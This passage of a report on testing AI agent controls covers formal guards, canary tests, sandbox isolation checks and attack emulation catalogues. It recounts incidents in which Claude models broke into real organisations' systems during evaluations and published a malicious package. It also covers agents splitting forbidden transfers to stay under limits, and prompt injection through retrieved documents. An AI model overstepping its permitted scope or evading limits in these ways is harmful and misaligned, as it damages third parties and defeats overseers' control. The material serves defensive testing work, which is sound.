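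Hossain and Mahmud also found a fault in their test setup. From the second model call of a turn onward, Dispach placed the user's message after the actions taken in response to it. They noticed this only when they logged the raw requests to the model, because the transcripts didn't show it. In 23 of 36 replies, Sonnet wrote that the change had been made before the user asked for it. The first call in each case was unaffected, but counts that depend on later calls may change when they rerun the study.

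### A guard with a mathematical proof

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, went further in establishing that a control decides correctly. Their guard checks each proposed tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. When the model proposes a call, the guard takes the facts from the live database instead of trusting the model's description of them. It admits the call only if all of these hold:

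- at least one rule permits the call;
- the call meets every requirement that applies to it;
- no prohibition applies;
- the evaluation finishes without an error.

The guard therefore fails closed, denying a call when data is missing. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that, for every possible history of calls, the guard's decision matches the formal meaning of the policy. NIST would call this an examination, and it is an unusually thorough one. Because the proof takes the policy as given, it would have caught a reversed condition like the one in OpenAI's sample guardrail only if the policy itself stated the condition correctly. The proof also assumes that every relevant call passes through the guard and that the facts the guard receives are accurate.

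The test of the guard used τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: without the guard, with a guard that returned only a denial, and with a guard that also returned an explanation of which rule the call had broken.

To get a baseline, Sankar and colleagues replayed the records of the unguarded runs through the guard's rules. They found at least 33 forbidden calls that had run and changed something, in 28 of the 1,390 runs. Most of these calls skipped a required earlier step or didn't fit the current state of the record. The true number may be higher, because the replay couldn't check whether the customer had consented.

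The guard blocked 1,702 calls, and none of them ran. This total is much larger than 33, but it isn't a count of harms prevented, because it covers two sets of guarded runs and agents often retried. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, made 271 blocked calls for only 141 distinct actions when it got bare denials. Many calls would also have failed without a guard, since the unguarded runs contained 312 invalid calls and none of them changed anything. Among the blocked calls, 164 broke only rules that were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 72 resulted from faults in the software connecting the guard to the benchmark. The 33 calls are therefore better evidence of what the guard was needed for.

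Sankar and colleagues say forbidden calls are absent "by construction", because the guard only passes on calls it has admitted. They confirmed this by replaying the executed calls through the same rules. But such a replay can't reveal a mistake in those rules, so a more independent check is useful.

A language model judged whether any executed call broke the benchmark's written policy. It flagged 9.7% of runs without the guard and 6.5% of runs with the guard and explanations. An audit of the 88 flagged guarded runs found errors by the judge, requirements missing from the Lean policy, and incorrect records of customer consent. In these tests, a separate model stood in for the confirmation screen. When it wrongly recorded a yes, the guard could follow its rules exactly and still allow an action the customer hadn't approved.

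### What the blocking cost

The agents completed 72.7% of the τ²-bench tasks without the guard, 68.9% with bare denials and 70.9% with explanations. The drop with explanations wasn't statistically significant, but this doesn't rule out that the guard lowers task success. The effect ranged across models from a gain of 4.4 percentage points to a loss of 6.5. Success fell by 7.9 points on the shop's tasks and rose slightly on the airline and phone company tasks.

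On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the guard blocked far more legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read records but not to change them. The success rate of direct prompt injection fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Much of the protection came from refusing nearly all changes, including legitimate ones. The phone company tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. There, the success rate on legitimate tasks was 75.1% without the guard and 75.3% with it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

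In all 289 of the remaining successful attacks, the guard worked as designed and allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's reply, such as a false statement about company policy or a wrong bill amount. A record of blocked tool calls wouldn't show this harm, which is why AMTSO's outcome classes start from the harmful outcome.

A control that does block an action may do so by mistake, or may only delay the action. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of conversational attacks on tool-using agents, compares the calls that two guards blocked during benign tasks with the calls each task authorised. Tool-Guard blocked something in 32 of 1,242 benign episodes, and every call it blocked was unauthorised. Policy-Guard blocked something in 307 episodes.

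In 175 cases, Policy-Guard held back an authorised call until the agent completed a step such as getting explicit confirmation, then let it pass. A log entry for the first attempt would show a block, even though the authorised action later took effect. Policy-Guard never approved another 147 authorised calls, which occurred in 101 episodes, 100 of which failed. A tester therefore has to check the end of the episode as well as the verdict, and know whether the task authorised the call.

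### How often the agent tried

A control that blocks well can make an agent look safer than it is. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, argue that evaluations based only on outcomes miss the agent's attempts to break the rules. Unless someone counts the attempts, an agent that repeatedly requests forbidden refunds looks the same as one that never does, because no forbidden refund appears in the accounts in either case.

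Yu and colleagues simulated a bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. In one version the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and in the other it recorded them but let them complete. The models were Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, both far behind current ones. On tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the bank blocked them, and completed one in 41% of cases when the bank only recorded them. They conclude that enforcement suppressed nearly half of the model's unsafe intentions.

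The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The 41% comes from the version in which the bank blocked nothing, so blocking can't explain why it is lower than 82%. Either the model behaved differently in the two versions or the two rates measure different things. Hossain and Mahmud provide better evidence for the underlying concern because they recorded both attempted and saved changes in the same runs. They took the idea of separate counts from Yu and colleagues. With the floor in place, their models tried to save changes in 65 cases and saved none.

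Those attempts strengthen the evidence that the floor blocks changes. They are also a reason to worry that the models might make the same change through a route the floor doesn't cover. If the refund gateway stops 50 over-limit refunds in a week, the operator has good evidence that the gateway works and good reason to check whether the agent can reach the payment system another way.

The objection is therefore a reason to log attempts, but it doesn't cast doubt on blocks. The enforcement point is a natural place to log them because every call the control checks reaches it. However, a count made there includes only the attempts that the control's rules recognise. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the model moved a forbidden total of $2,000 although no single transfer exceeded the limit, so a count of over-limit transfers would have missed it.

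Attempt counts can also be too high. *Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of whether models that refuse harmful requests in text also avoid harmful tool calls, used automatic rules to recognise forbidden calls. The rules also flagged 147 of 3,887 legitimate interactions (3.8%). The rate was 14.2% for a DeepSeek model that called tools readily. The overall rate rose from 1.8% with a neutral prompt to 7.7% with one that encouraged tool use. The study deliberately used legitimate requests close to the boundary of what was forbidden, so the error on clearly forbidden requests is probably smaller. A tester can estimate how many recorded attempts are false positives by running legitimate requests through the same counting rules.

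## Canary tests and isolation checks before a run

A baseline run lets the forbidden action succeed, which is often too risky on a system that real customers use. In a canary test, the operator instead attempts a harmless action that the control should block, and checks whether it does. The best-known example is a 68-character file used since the 1990s to check antivirus software.

### The EICAR test file

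Antivirus researchers get requests for live viruses from people who only want to check that their software is set up correctly. *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006), from the European antivirus research institute EICAR, compares testing with a live virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. EICAR offers a harmless test file instead.

The file is a program that only prints a line identifying itself. It contains no viral code, but most antivirus products treat it as a virus because their makers have agreed to. Its designers kept it short and plain so that a helpdesk operator could read it over the phone and the customer could type it into a text editor.

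AMTSO's page for this test tells users that if they can download the file, their product is misconfigured or doesn't follow industry practice, so a product has to block the download to pass. Trend Micro, a security company, uses a weaker criterion. It says the software should quarantine the file, but tells administrators to confirm that real-time scanning works by looking for a detection in a list of events. A product that recorded the file and left it in place would also pass. An administrator can avoid this mistake by checking whether the file is still there.

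A pass shows that the product is installed and switched on, and how it responds when it finds something. It shows very little about how the product handles real attacks, as AMTSO explained in *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), a paper it adopted in February 2012. A scanner recognises the EICAR file by its exact content, but it finds much real malware by analysing how a program is built or what it does, and the test doesn't exercise those methods. AMTSO also warns against assuming that a product will handle real malware the same way as the test file, so a product that blocks the test file may not block real malware even when it detects it.

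A failed test can also be ambiguous, because vendors don't have to support the EICAR test file. Using an agreed test file carries a small risk that products will mistake real malware for it, as many did with a worm before EICAR tightened the file's definition in 2003.

Other researchers built Spycar, a set of harmless programs that imitated the behaviour of spyware, to test products more realistically. Its makers compared the EICAR file to the test button on a smoke detector, and Spycar to a safe imitation of a real fire. But vendors learned to recognise the Spycar programs themselves, so a product could pass without analysing any behaviour. AMTSO judged that Spycar had long been of little use for evaluating products. Any published test of agent controls could lose its value in the same way.

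### One canary for each path

A canary can also show whether a control covers a particular path. EICAR offers its file in a zip archive and in a zip nested inside another, which lets users see how many archive layers their scanner checks. In June 2013, AMTSO released separate checks for different features, so a product can pass one and fail another. Virus Bulletin's *AMTSO unveils product setup check tools* (2013) lists checks for downloads the user starts, downloads that start automatically, phishing pages, potentially unwanted software and the connection to the vendor's online lookup service.

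The check for the lookup service, CloudCar, requires the product to detect the file when the network is connected and not to detect it when the network is disconnected. The disconnected test shows that the detection came from the online service rather than the product's local database, much as a baseline run shows that a refund is missing because of the gateway.

For some agent controls, a canary is more informative than the EICAR file is for a virus scanner. If an operator has an agent request an $800 refund for a test customer, the gateway compares the amount with its $500 limit just as it would for a real customer. A block is therefore good evidence that the gateway would also stop a real $800 refund sent along the same path. A guardrail that looks for prompt injection is more like a virus scanner, because it might stop a well-known test phrase and miss an attack in different words.

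### Canary tokens

A canary token is a lure, such as a false password, that legitimate users have no reason to touch, and it alerts its owner when someone does. Unlike a canary test, it doesn't check whether a control blocks anything. Krebs on Security (2023) describes a token that looks like the digital keys to an Amazon cloud account. The keys give no access to anything, but the token doesn't stop a thief from taking real keys stored beside it.

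Grafana Labs, a software company, had planted false Amazon keys among the secrets attached to its code repositories. An attacker copied the secrets and then ran a program to find out which of them worked. When the program tried the false keys, Grafana Labs got an alert, but the attacker already had the secrets.

An alert doesn't always show that data left. *What are Canarytokens?*, by Thinkst, the company that makes them, describes a type that sends an alert when a computer looks up a particular domain name. A computer normally looks up a name before it connects, so an agent could trigger the alert even if a firewall then blocked the connection. If no alert comes, the operator learns only that nothing triggered that token, or that the alert failed.

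### Synthetic secrets and servers the tester controls

AMTSO's 2026 guidelines for agent security products include a test that uses invented sensitive data. The tester marks the data so it can be recognised, puts it where the agent can read it, and runs a scenario in which an unprotected agent would send it to a server the tester provides. In AMTSO's examples, an agent exports database rows to an outside address, puts secrets into a support ticket, or sends a confidential document to a fake external service.

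The tester then checks the server's records to see what got past the control. If the marker arrives, the control didn't block the transfer, even if its dashboard shows a denial. If a request arrives without the marker, the control may have removed the sensitive data, which AMTSO also counts as prevention. If nothing arrives, the tester still needs a baseline run before concluding that the control blocked the transfer.

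The tester has to read these records carefully, because a search for the exact marker would miss data that the agent had summarised before sending it. A control might also come to recognise the marker itself, as antivirus products did with Spycar.

AMTSO also asks testers to report which tools were real and which were stand-ins. If a tester replaces the company's email tool with a dummy, for example, a block shows that the control can stop a call to the dummy, but the real tool might have another way to send mail.

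Testers can check a sandbox that should have no internet access in the same way. They try a harmless action, connecting from inside the sandbox to a server they control, and the connection should fail. In 2026, Anthropic found that several of its test environments would not have passed this check.

### Models that were told they had no internet access

Anthropic tests how well its Claude models can hack before it releases them. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a security company, built some of the environments.

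The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the misconfiguration. The models also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products, because the exercises were meant to measure what the underlying models could do.

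Anthropic started looking for such cases on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident in its own testing. It found transcripts that suggested internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By July 24, it had identified three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. On July 27, it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic published its account on July 30.

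Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It had happened in January, before the other three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, describes all four.

| Model | Runs | What the model did outside the test | What ended the run |
|---|---|---|---|
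| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Gained administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget, the amount of text it could process |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
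| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that its target was real and stopped |

The seven runs each included about 10 to 34 hours of active work. None of the endings in the table was a block. The token budget and the time limit would have ended a harmless run too. In the fourth case, the model stopped on its own, and when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it mostly continued the attack.

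PyPI, the public repository where Mythos 5 had published its package, automatically removed the package in less than an hour, but the 15 systems had already installed it.

The abort command also failed in the January run because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise and tried to abort. It tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other ways to reach the target and eventually found the open connection. Testing the abort command before the run would probably have revealed the fault.

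### What the transcripts could and couldn't do

The transcripts recorded the models' actions in detail. In one Opus 4.7 run, the model wrote that it had found a real website. But nobody was reading the transcripts as they were written, and they had no effect on the runs. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

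Sampling is a poor way to find incidents this rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found incidents in six of them, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read a random 1% of those transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six.

Monitoring the logs is also hard when the agent's task is to attack something. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that most existing monitoring tools flag both the attacks a model is supposed to carry out and the ones it isn't. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

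Even the dedicated review missed the January incident, because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for relevant transcripts overlooked a set from environments that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

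This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's records contain no fifth case of that kind, but it depends on what the first scan recognised and on Claude's judgement of the rest. It came about seven months too late to help the organisation that the early Opus 4.6 had broken into.

If a route to the internet is open, a test connection along it before the run will succeed the first time, even if only one model in 23,500, or none, would go on to attack a company. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully validating all internet access paths beforehand, together with real-time monitoring, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

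The word "all" matters because a single test can miss a way out. In the Opus 4.7 incident, one test from inside would probably have found the environment's direct internet connection. But Mythos 5 got out with credentials it had discovered during the exercise. A test from the machine where it started might have failed to connect, and the tester would then have wrongly concluded that the environment was sealed.

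### Why the misunderstanding lasted

Irregular traces the fault to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic says each of the three incidents it reported in July involved a different fictional scenario. If Anthropic is right, repairing one scenario wouldn't have been enough, and each environment needed its own check.

Other Irregular customers had the same problem. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that Meta and OpenAI also named Irregular's environment in their statements about incidents. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, a misconfiguration there let one of OpenAI's models reach the internet, and the model compromised a website with the same name as the fictional target. Several companies with strong security teams had therefore relied on the same isolation without finding the fault beforehand.

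Anthropic's models used an internet connection that was open all along. ITPro describes the agents as having "escaped", which suggests they defeated a barrier, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction stating that, according to Anthropic, its models had not escaped. The difference affects how an operator should fix the problem, because a stronger sandbox wouldn't have helped if someone had left its internet connection on.

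The prompt probably made matters worse by telling the models "you have no internet access" when no control blocked that access. The models used this statement to interpret what they found. In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks largely to the models' false belief that they were offline. In September, it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, because they had seen plenty of evidence that the systems were real.

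An operator can't rely on an agent to notice or report that its isolation has failed. Mythos 5 is the clearest example. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement from the model that new evidence pointed to the real internet.

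### The measures of August 2026

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow a set of practices, which it also follows internally.

By default, a cybersecurity evaluation should run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's interface. The evaluator should verify this configuration before every evaluation. Checking only when the environment is built isn't enough, because settings and the internet both change. Irregular had searched for real companies with the same name as its fictional one but missed an obscure website. It now recommends rechecking evaluations before each run, since someone can register a matching name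 at any time.

Reading the configuration would miss a defect like the one in Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime. Anthropic recommends both reading the configuration and testing the sandbox before a partner starts a series of evaluations. The model first analyses the configuration for weaknesses. It then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the test, which runs without internet access. Ideally, it also runs inside a second sandbox, because without one a successful escape could itself become an incident.

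Evaluators should also confirm that the model can complete the exercise. In three of the four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after failing to reach or break into its intended target. A check beforehand wouldn't have prevented all three, because the early Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable after the run had started.

Prompts should now express limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of making claims about the environment. An instruction remains valid even if the network settings are wrong. Anthropic's September experiments suggest that instructions help, but that their effect can fade quickly. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points shortly before harmful actions, adding a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the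 last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

The measure that can block an action is a new classifier, which judges the agent's behaviour while it works. It looks for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it stops the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In the incidents, by contrast, each harmful call was logged and then reviewed weeks or months later. Anthropic has since replayed the incidents against this classifier and other monitors.

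Because the classifier can stop only the attempts it recognises, it is a second layer and doesn't replace isolation.

Anthropic also asks its partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and to end any run that leaves its permitted scope. Such a monitor blocks the first forbidden connection only if it reacts quickly enough.

Anthropic has resumed the evaluations it paused while introducing these measures. During the pause, it scanned transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In the runs that used its own sandbox tools, it found no model that broke through the sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. Such mistakes evidently occur with more than one supplier, which supports checking the sandbox before every run.

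### What an isolation check can miss

Some evaluations need internet access, so they can't use a check that expects every connection to fail. Irregular argues that some attack scenarios are unrealistic without internet access, because real attackers use it. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on August 4 in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately connected it. For unreleased models, Anthropic says it will work with outside evaluators to decide whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope. This ability is harder to test than a closed connection, because the control has to distinguish permitted from forbidden traffic.

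Testing known paths also can't find an unknown flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment and had then accessed the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A sandbox with such a flaw can block every test connection, because the route out opens only when something exploits the flaw.

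Having a model try to escape the sandbox goes further, since the model may find weaknesses that nobody has listed. But if it fails, that shows only that this model didn't find a way out in the time it had. A more capable model might still find one.

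## Atomic test libraries and adversary emulation

A canary test or an isolation check covers only the actions that an operator thought to try. Teams that defend computer networks can instead base tests on a shared list of what attackers have done. An atomic test is a small script that reproduces one technique from that list. Adversary emulation uses the list to reproduce a known attacker's behaviour as a connected sequence of steps.

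### MITRE's catalogue of attacks

The shared list is ATT&CK, which MITRE, a US not-for-profit research organisation, maintains. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of attackers' tactics and techniques, based on real-world observations. A tactic is an attacker's goal, such as staying hidden, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Each technique has a number. For example, T1070 is Indicator Removal, in which an attacker removes traces, and T1070.004 is one form of it, File Deletion.

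According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the version of ATT&CK released on October 13, 2026 has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its main part, which covers attacks on organisations' computers and networks. That part also has 703 detection strategies, almost one for each technique or sub-technique, but only 44 mitigations, which are more general. A team that starts from ATT&CK therefore gets more specific help with noticing an attack than with stopping it.

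The catalogue also changes often enough to affect old test results. In April 2026, MITRE split its Defense Evasion tactic in two, so teams that had filed results under that name had to sort them again. The October version added a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, as well as techniques that involve AI.

### One test, step by step

ATT&CK describes attacks but doesn't include scripts for reproducing them. Atomic Red Team, a free library from the security company Red Canary, supplies many of these scripts. Red Canary calls the tests "atomic" because each is a small component that harmlessly simulates one attacker activity. The library doesn't cover every technique. Since March 2026, its website has let users see which ones have no test, according to Red Canary's *Atomic Newsletter* (2026).

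Before running anything, users should get permission from the system's owner and set up a test machine that resembles their real ones, with its security product switched on. This advice comes from Atomic Red Team's *Getting started*, which also explains how the library organises its tests. One of the simplest deletes a single file on a Linux or Mac computer. Real intruders delete files to leave less evidence, but this test deletes only an empty file made for the purpose. The entry, which *T1070.004* presents in readable form, has these parts:

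- **Technique number.** The test is in the folder for T1070.004, which links it to MITRE's description of the attack.
- **Prerequisite.** The file must exist. The entry includes a check for it and a way to create it if it is missing.
- **Action.** The script deletes the file.
- **Cleanup.** The script removes the folder that held the file.

The entry doesn't check whether the security product stopped the deletion. *Getting started* leaves that to the operator, with the instruction to "Note what information, if any, is collected by your security solution."

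The operator therefore has to check both the file and the product's records before the cleanup. If the file is still there and the product has a record of stopping the deletion, the product probably prevented it. If the file is gone, the product did not prevent the deletion. It may have alerted someone, logged the deletion without alerting anyone, or missed it. If the file is still there but the product has no record of responding, the script may have failed.

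The timing of the check matters because the cleanup removes the whole folder. An operator who runs every step automatically and looks afterwards will find no file even if the product blocked the deletion. The file will also be absent if someone skipped the prerequisite and the file never existed. Even a correctly prepared test does not replace the baseline run that AMTSO asks for, because the prerequisite confirms only that the file exists, not that the deletion would succeed with the product switched off.

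Running a test doesn't always show what happened. Splunk, which makes log analysis software, published the results of another T1070 test from December 2020. Splunk's *Atomic Red Team* includes a log of the computer's activity during the run but lists the result as "Return value unclear", so someone would have to work out from the log whether the action took effect.

The operator also has to decide beforehand what the right result is. According to Red Canary's *Atomic Red Team*, the library's primary objective is to evaluate whether monitoring products generate records that help identify an attacker. For the file test, a log entry may be the right result, because people and programs delete temporary files all day. Many techniques in the catalogue leave traces that look the same as harmless activity, according to the *2025 Impact Report* of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research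 centre funded by its member organisations. A product that blocked all such activity would stop people from working.

An agent's operator can often be stricter. If a customer-service agent has no reason to delete files, the operator can forbid all deletion, and the test then passes only if the file still exists afterward.

### Emulating a known attacker

An emulation plan is based on reports about a particular group of attackers. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Adversary Emulation Library* (2020) has full plans for 11 groups, including FIN6, a criminal group that stole and sold payment card data. The FIN6 plan begins with gaining access to a network and ends with taking data out of it. Each step builds on the one before, as it would in a real breach.

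However, few public reports explain how attackers link techniques together. MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* describes how MITRE staff built an earlier plan for a group called APT3. They read about what the group's tools could do, listed other ways to produce the same behaviour, and drew on their general experience of simulated attacks to supply a sample order. Testers were to behave broadly like APT3, with some freedom in how they carried out each step. A network that withstands such a plan has therefore withstood a partly reconstructed attack, and the real group might do things in another order.

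People can carry out a plan by hand or with software such as Caldera, MITRE's free emulation platform. Caldera stores single attack steps, called abilities, and can run them as a chain. According to ADMIN Magazine, this lets an organisation simulate a complex attack without an on-site red team (specialists who play the attacker). The software index Ecosyste.ms lists a plugin that converts the Center's plans for use in Caldera.

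As with an atomic test, someone still has to establish what happened at each step. MITRE also uses emulation to evaluate commercial security products.

### Single tests and sequences compared

Atomic tests take less than five minutes each and need little preparation, according to Red Canary's *Test your endpoint and identity security with open source tools*. But full emulation plans can be "cost prohibitive and very complex to execute", as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Micro Emulation Plans* (2023) acknowledges.

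The Center's answer is a shorter kind of plan, called a micro plan, which automates a few techniques that attackers commonly use together. Its library has 12 micro plans, and organisations without a red team can run them. In *Maturing Threat Informed Adversary Emulation with ATT&CK*, Tan (2025) advises teams new to emulation to start with atomic tests of the techniques that interest them and improve detection or prevention as needed.

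An atomic test is also easy to repeat because its script doesn't change. ADMIN Magazine calls manual emulation expensive and hard to repeat, but Caldera can rerun the same sequence after each change to the defences.

*Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2026) argues that organisations benefit from emulation only if they can keep reproducing the latest techniques. It presents a system in which language models turn reports about attacks into plans, run them, and recover from errors. This could keep tests current at a lower cost. But if the system writes a new plan for each run, results may differ because of the plan rather than the defences, so an operator comparing two versions of a control needs to keep the plan fixed.

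When a single control fails, an atomic test usually makes the fault easier to find. If the script deletes a file that the sandbox should protect, the operator can start by checking the sandbox's file rules. An emulation involves many controls, and an early block can leave the later ones untested. For example, if a control stops the second step of a five-step plan, the attack fails, but the test doesn't show whether the controls for steps three to five work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense designed its scenarios to run either end to end or as individual tests, so a team can test the later controls separately.

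Emulation is better at finding failures that appear only when steps are combined. One of the Center's micro plans covers an attacker who finds sensitive files, gathers them in one place, compresses them and sends them out. An employee preparing documents for an auditor might do all of this legitimately. If a team tests each action separately, its controls may correctly allow every one, and the team won't learn whether anything would stop the whole sequence. In the simulated bank that Yu and colleagues studied, a model moved a forbidden total through transfers that were each within the limit.

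Evidence from real attacks also suggests that the connections between steps matter. Anthropic compared malicious users of its models by the ATT&CK techniques they used. A cyber espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025 received the maximum risk score but used about as many techniques as medium-risk users. The campaign stood out because the attackers had an AI agent orchestrate the steps. A defender who tested each technique separately could have missed the orchestration that made the attack dangerous.

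The two methods overlap in practice. Red Canary lets users link atomic tests into "Chain Reactions", which don't have to represent any particular attacker. A team can use these to look for failures between steps without first building a full emulation plan, though how realistic the sequence is depends on the team.

### ATLAS and attacks on AI systems

MITRE has a second catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK and draws its entries from real attacks and realistic demonstrations by researchers. One case study describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that led to losses of more than $77 million.

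MITRE worked with the company Zenity to develop techniques aimed at agents, and added them to the catalogue in September 2025. The catalogue then had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The same release introduced labels for the strength of the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. An operator can use these labels to decide which attacks to test first.

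ATLAS describes several ways an attacker could get an agent to make a forbidden tool call. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds that ATLAS covers prompt injection well across agent architectures, including cases where malicious text in a project file causes an agent to misuse its tools. In February 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense used ATLAS to map attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. Its *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026) identified "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. A control that blocked one of these techniques could interrupt several attacks, but the map can't show whether an operator's control would block that technique.

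Because agents act on ordinary systems, an attack on one can involve techniques from both ATLAS and ATT&CK. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends exercises that combine the two. In its example, the attacker plants instructions in documents that the AI system retrieves, gets the agent to misuse a tool, and reaches a database. These steps come from ATLAS. The data theft that follows comes from ATT&CK, because it would look much the same if a human intruder had carried it out.

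### What has been released for agents

Caldera has supported some attacks on AI systems since early 2023, when the ATLAS team released two plugins, Arsenal and Almanac. MITRE added the techniques for agents more than two years later.

The Center started a larger effort, the Secure AI project, in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), two of the project's contributors, report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that its latest phase added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to the catalogue and developed guidance for emulating attacks on AI systems. The first scenarios covered prompt injection against organisations' chatbots. The team wrote the supporting code for Ansible, a tool for automating computer tasks, so that users could choose which model to test.

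When Cunningham and Dotter wrote on May 6, 2026, the code was "planned for public release" on GitHub, and the new Caldera plugins were still planned. In February, the Center's Sundar (2026) had promised more in *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, including emulation tools for ATLAS techniques and simulated environments to run them in.

By August 2026, MITRE had published one of the planned products, an ATLAS agent, on GitHub, but it answers questions about the catalogue and doesn't emulate attacks. The chatbot scenarios and their plugins don't seem to have come out by then. They weren't among the main repositories on the ATLAS page, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* included no announcement of their release in the weeks after the May article.

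Even after a release, the scenarios may provide little evidence about blocking. A chatbot that only answers questions makes no tool calls, so the test can show that an injected instruction changed its answer but not that a control stopped an action. Cunningham and Dotter don't explain how the scenarios distinguish a block from a refusal or a logged violation.

Several tools have some of the features of an atomic library for AI. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, groups its tests by ATLAS tactic. However, some of the tests in Promptfoo's *MITRE ATLAS* check whether the system refuses a harmful request, such as one about illegal drugs, so a model refusal would count as a pass.

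Microsoft's PyRIT, an open-source framework for testing generative AI, has a similar limitation. It can hold long conversations with a model and score the replies. But it has no built-in way to run an agent, call its tools or check whether a system enforces its limits, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*. Wilson (2025), in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, automatically tests an ATLAS mitigation during application development. The mitigation consists of guidelines for the model. Like instructions in a prompt, these guidelines can't block a tool call.

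No public library appears to offer atomic tests for agent controls. Operators have a catalogue of attacks and several ways to send hostile prompts to a model, but they lack a shared set of harmless actions that a control should block, each with a baseline run and a check on whether the action took effect.

Atomic Red Team can't fill this gap as it stands. If a tester runs the file-deletion script from a terminal, the command bypasses the agent's gateway. A block would show that the computer's own protection works, which is useful if the agent runs on that computer, but the gateway's rules would remain untested.

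A library for agents would also be harder to write. Deleting a file works much the same on most Linux computers, but one company's refund tool may have different names, arguments and limits from another's. The model may also decline to make the call. Sending the call straight to the gateway avoids this problem, but doesn't test what happens when the agent chooses its own route.

### Recognising the script

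Like Spycar, atomic tests are public, so vendors can learn to recognise them. For example, the file in the deletion test has a default name that contains the technique's number. Even without intending to cheat, a vendor may write a rule that fits the published example too closely. Sundar notes that attackers can evade many of defenders' detection rules with little effort.

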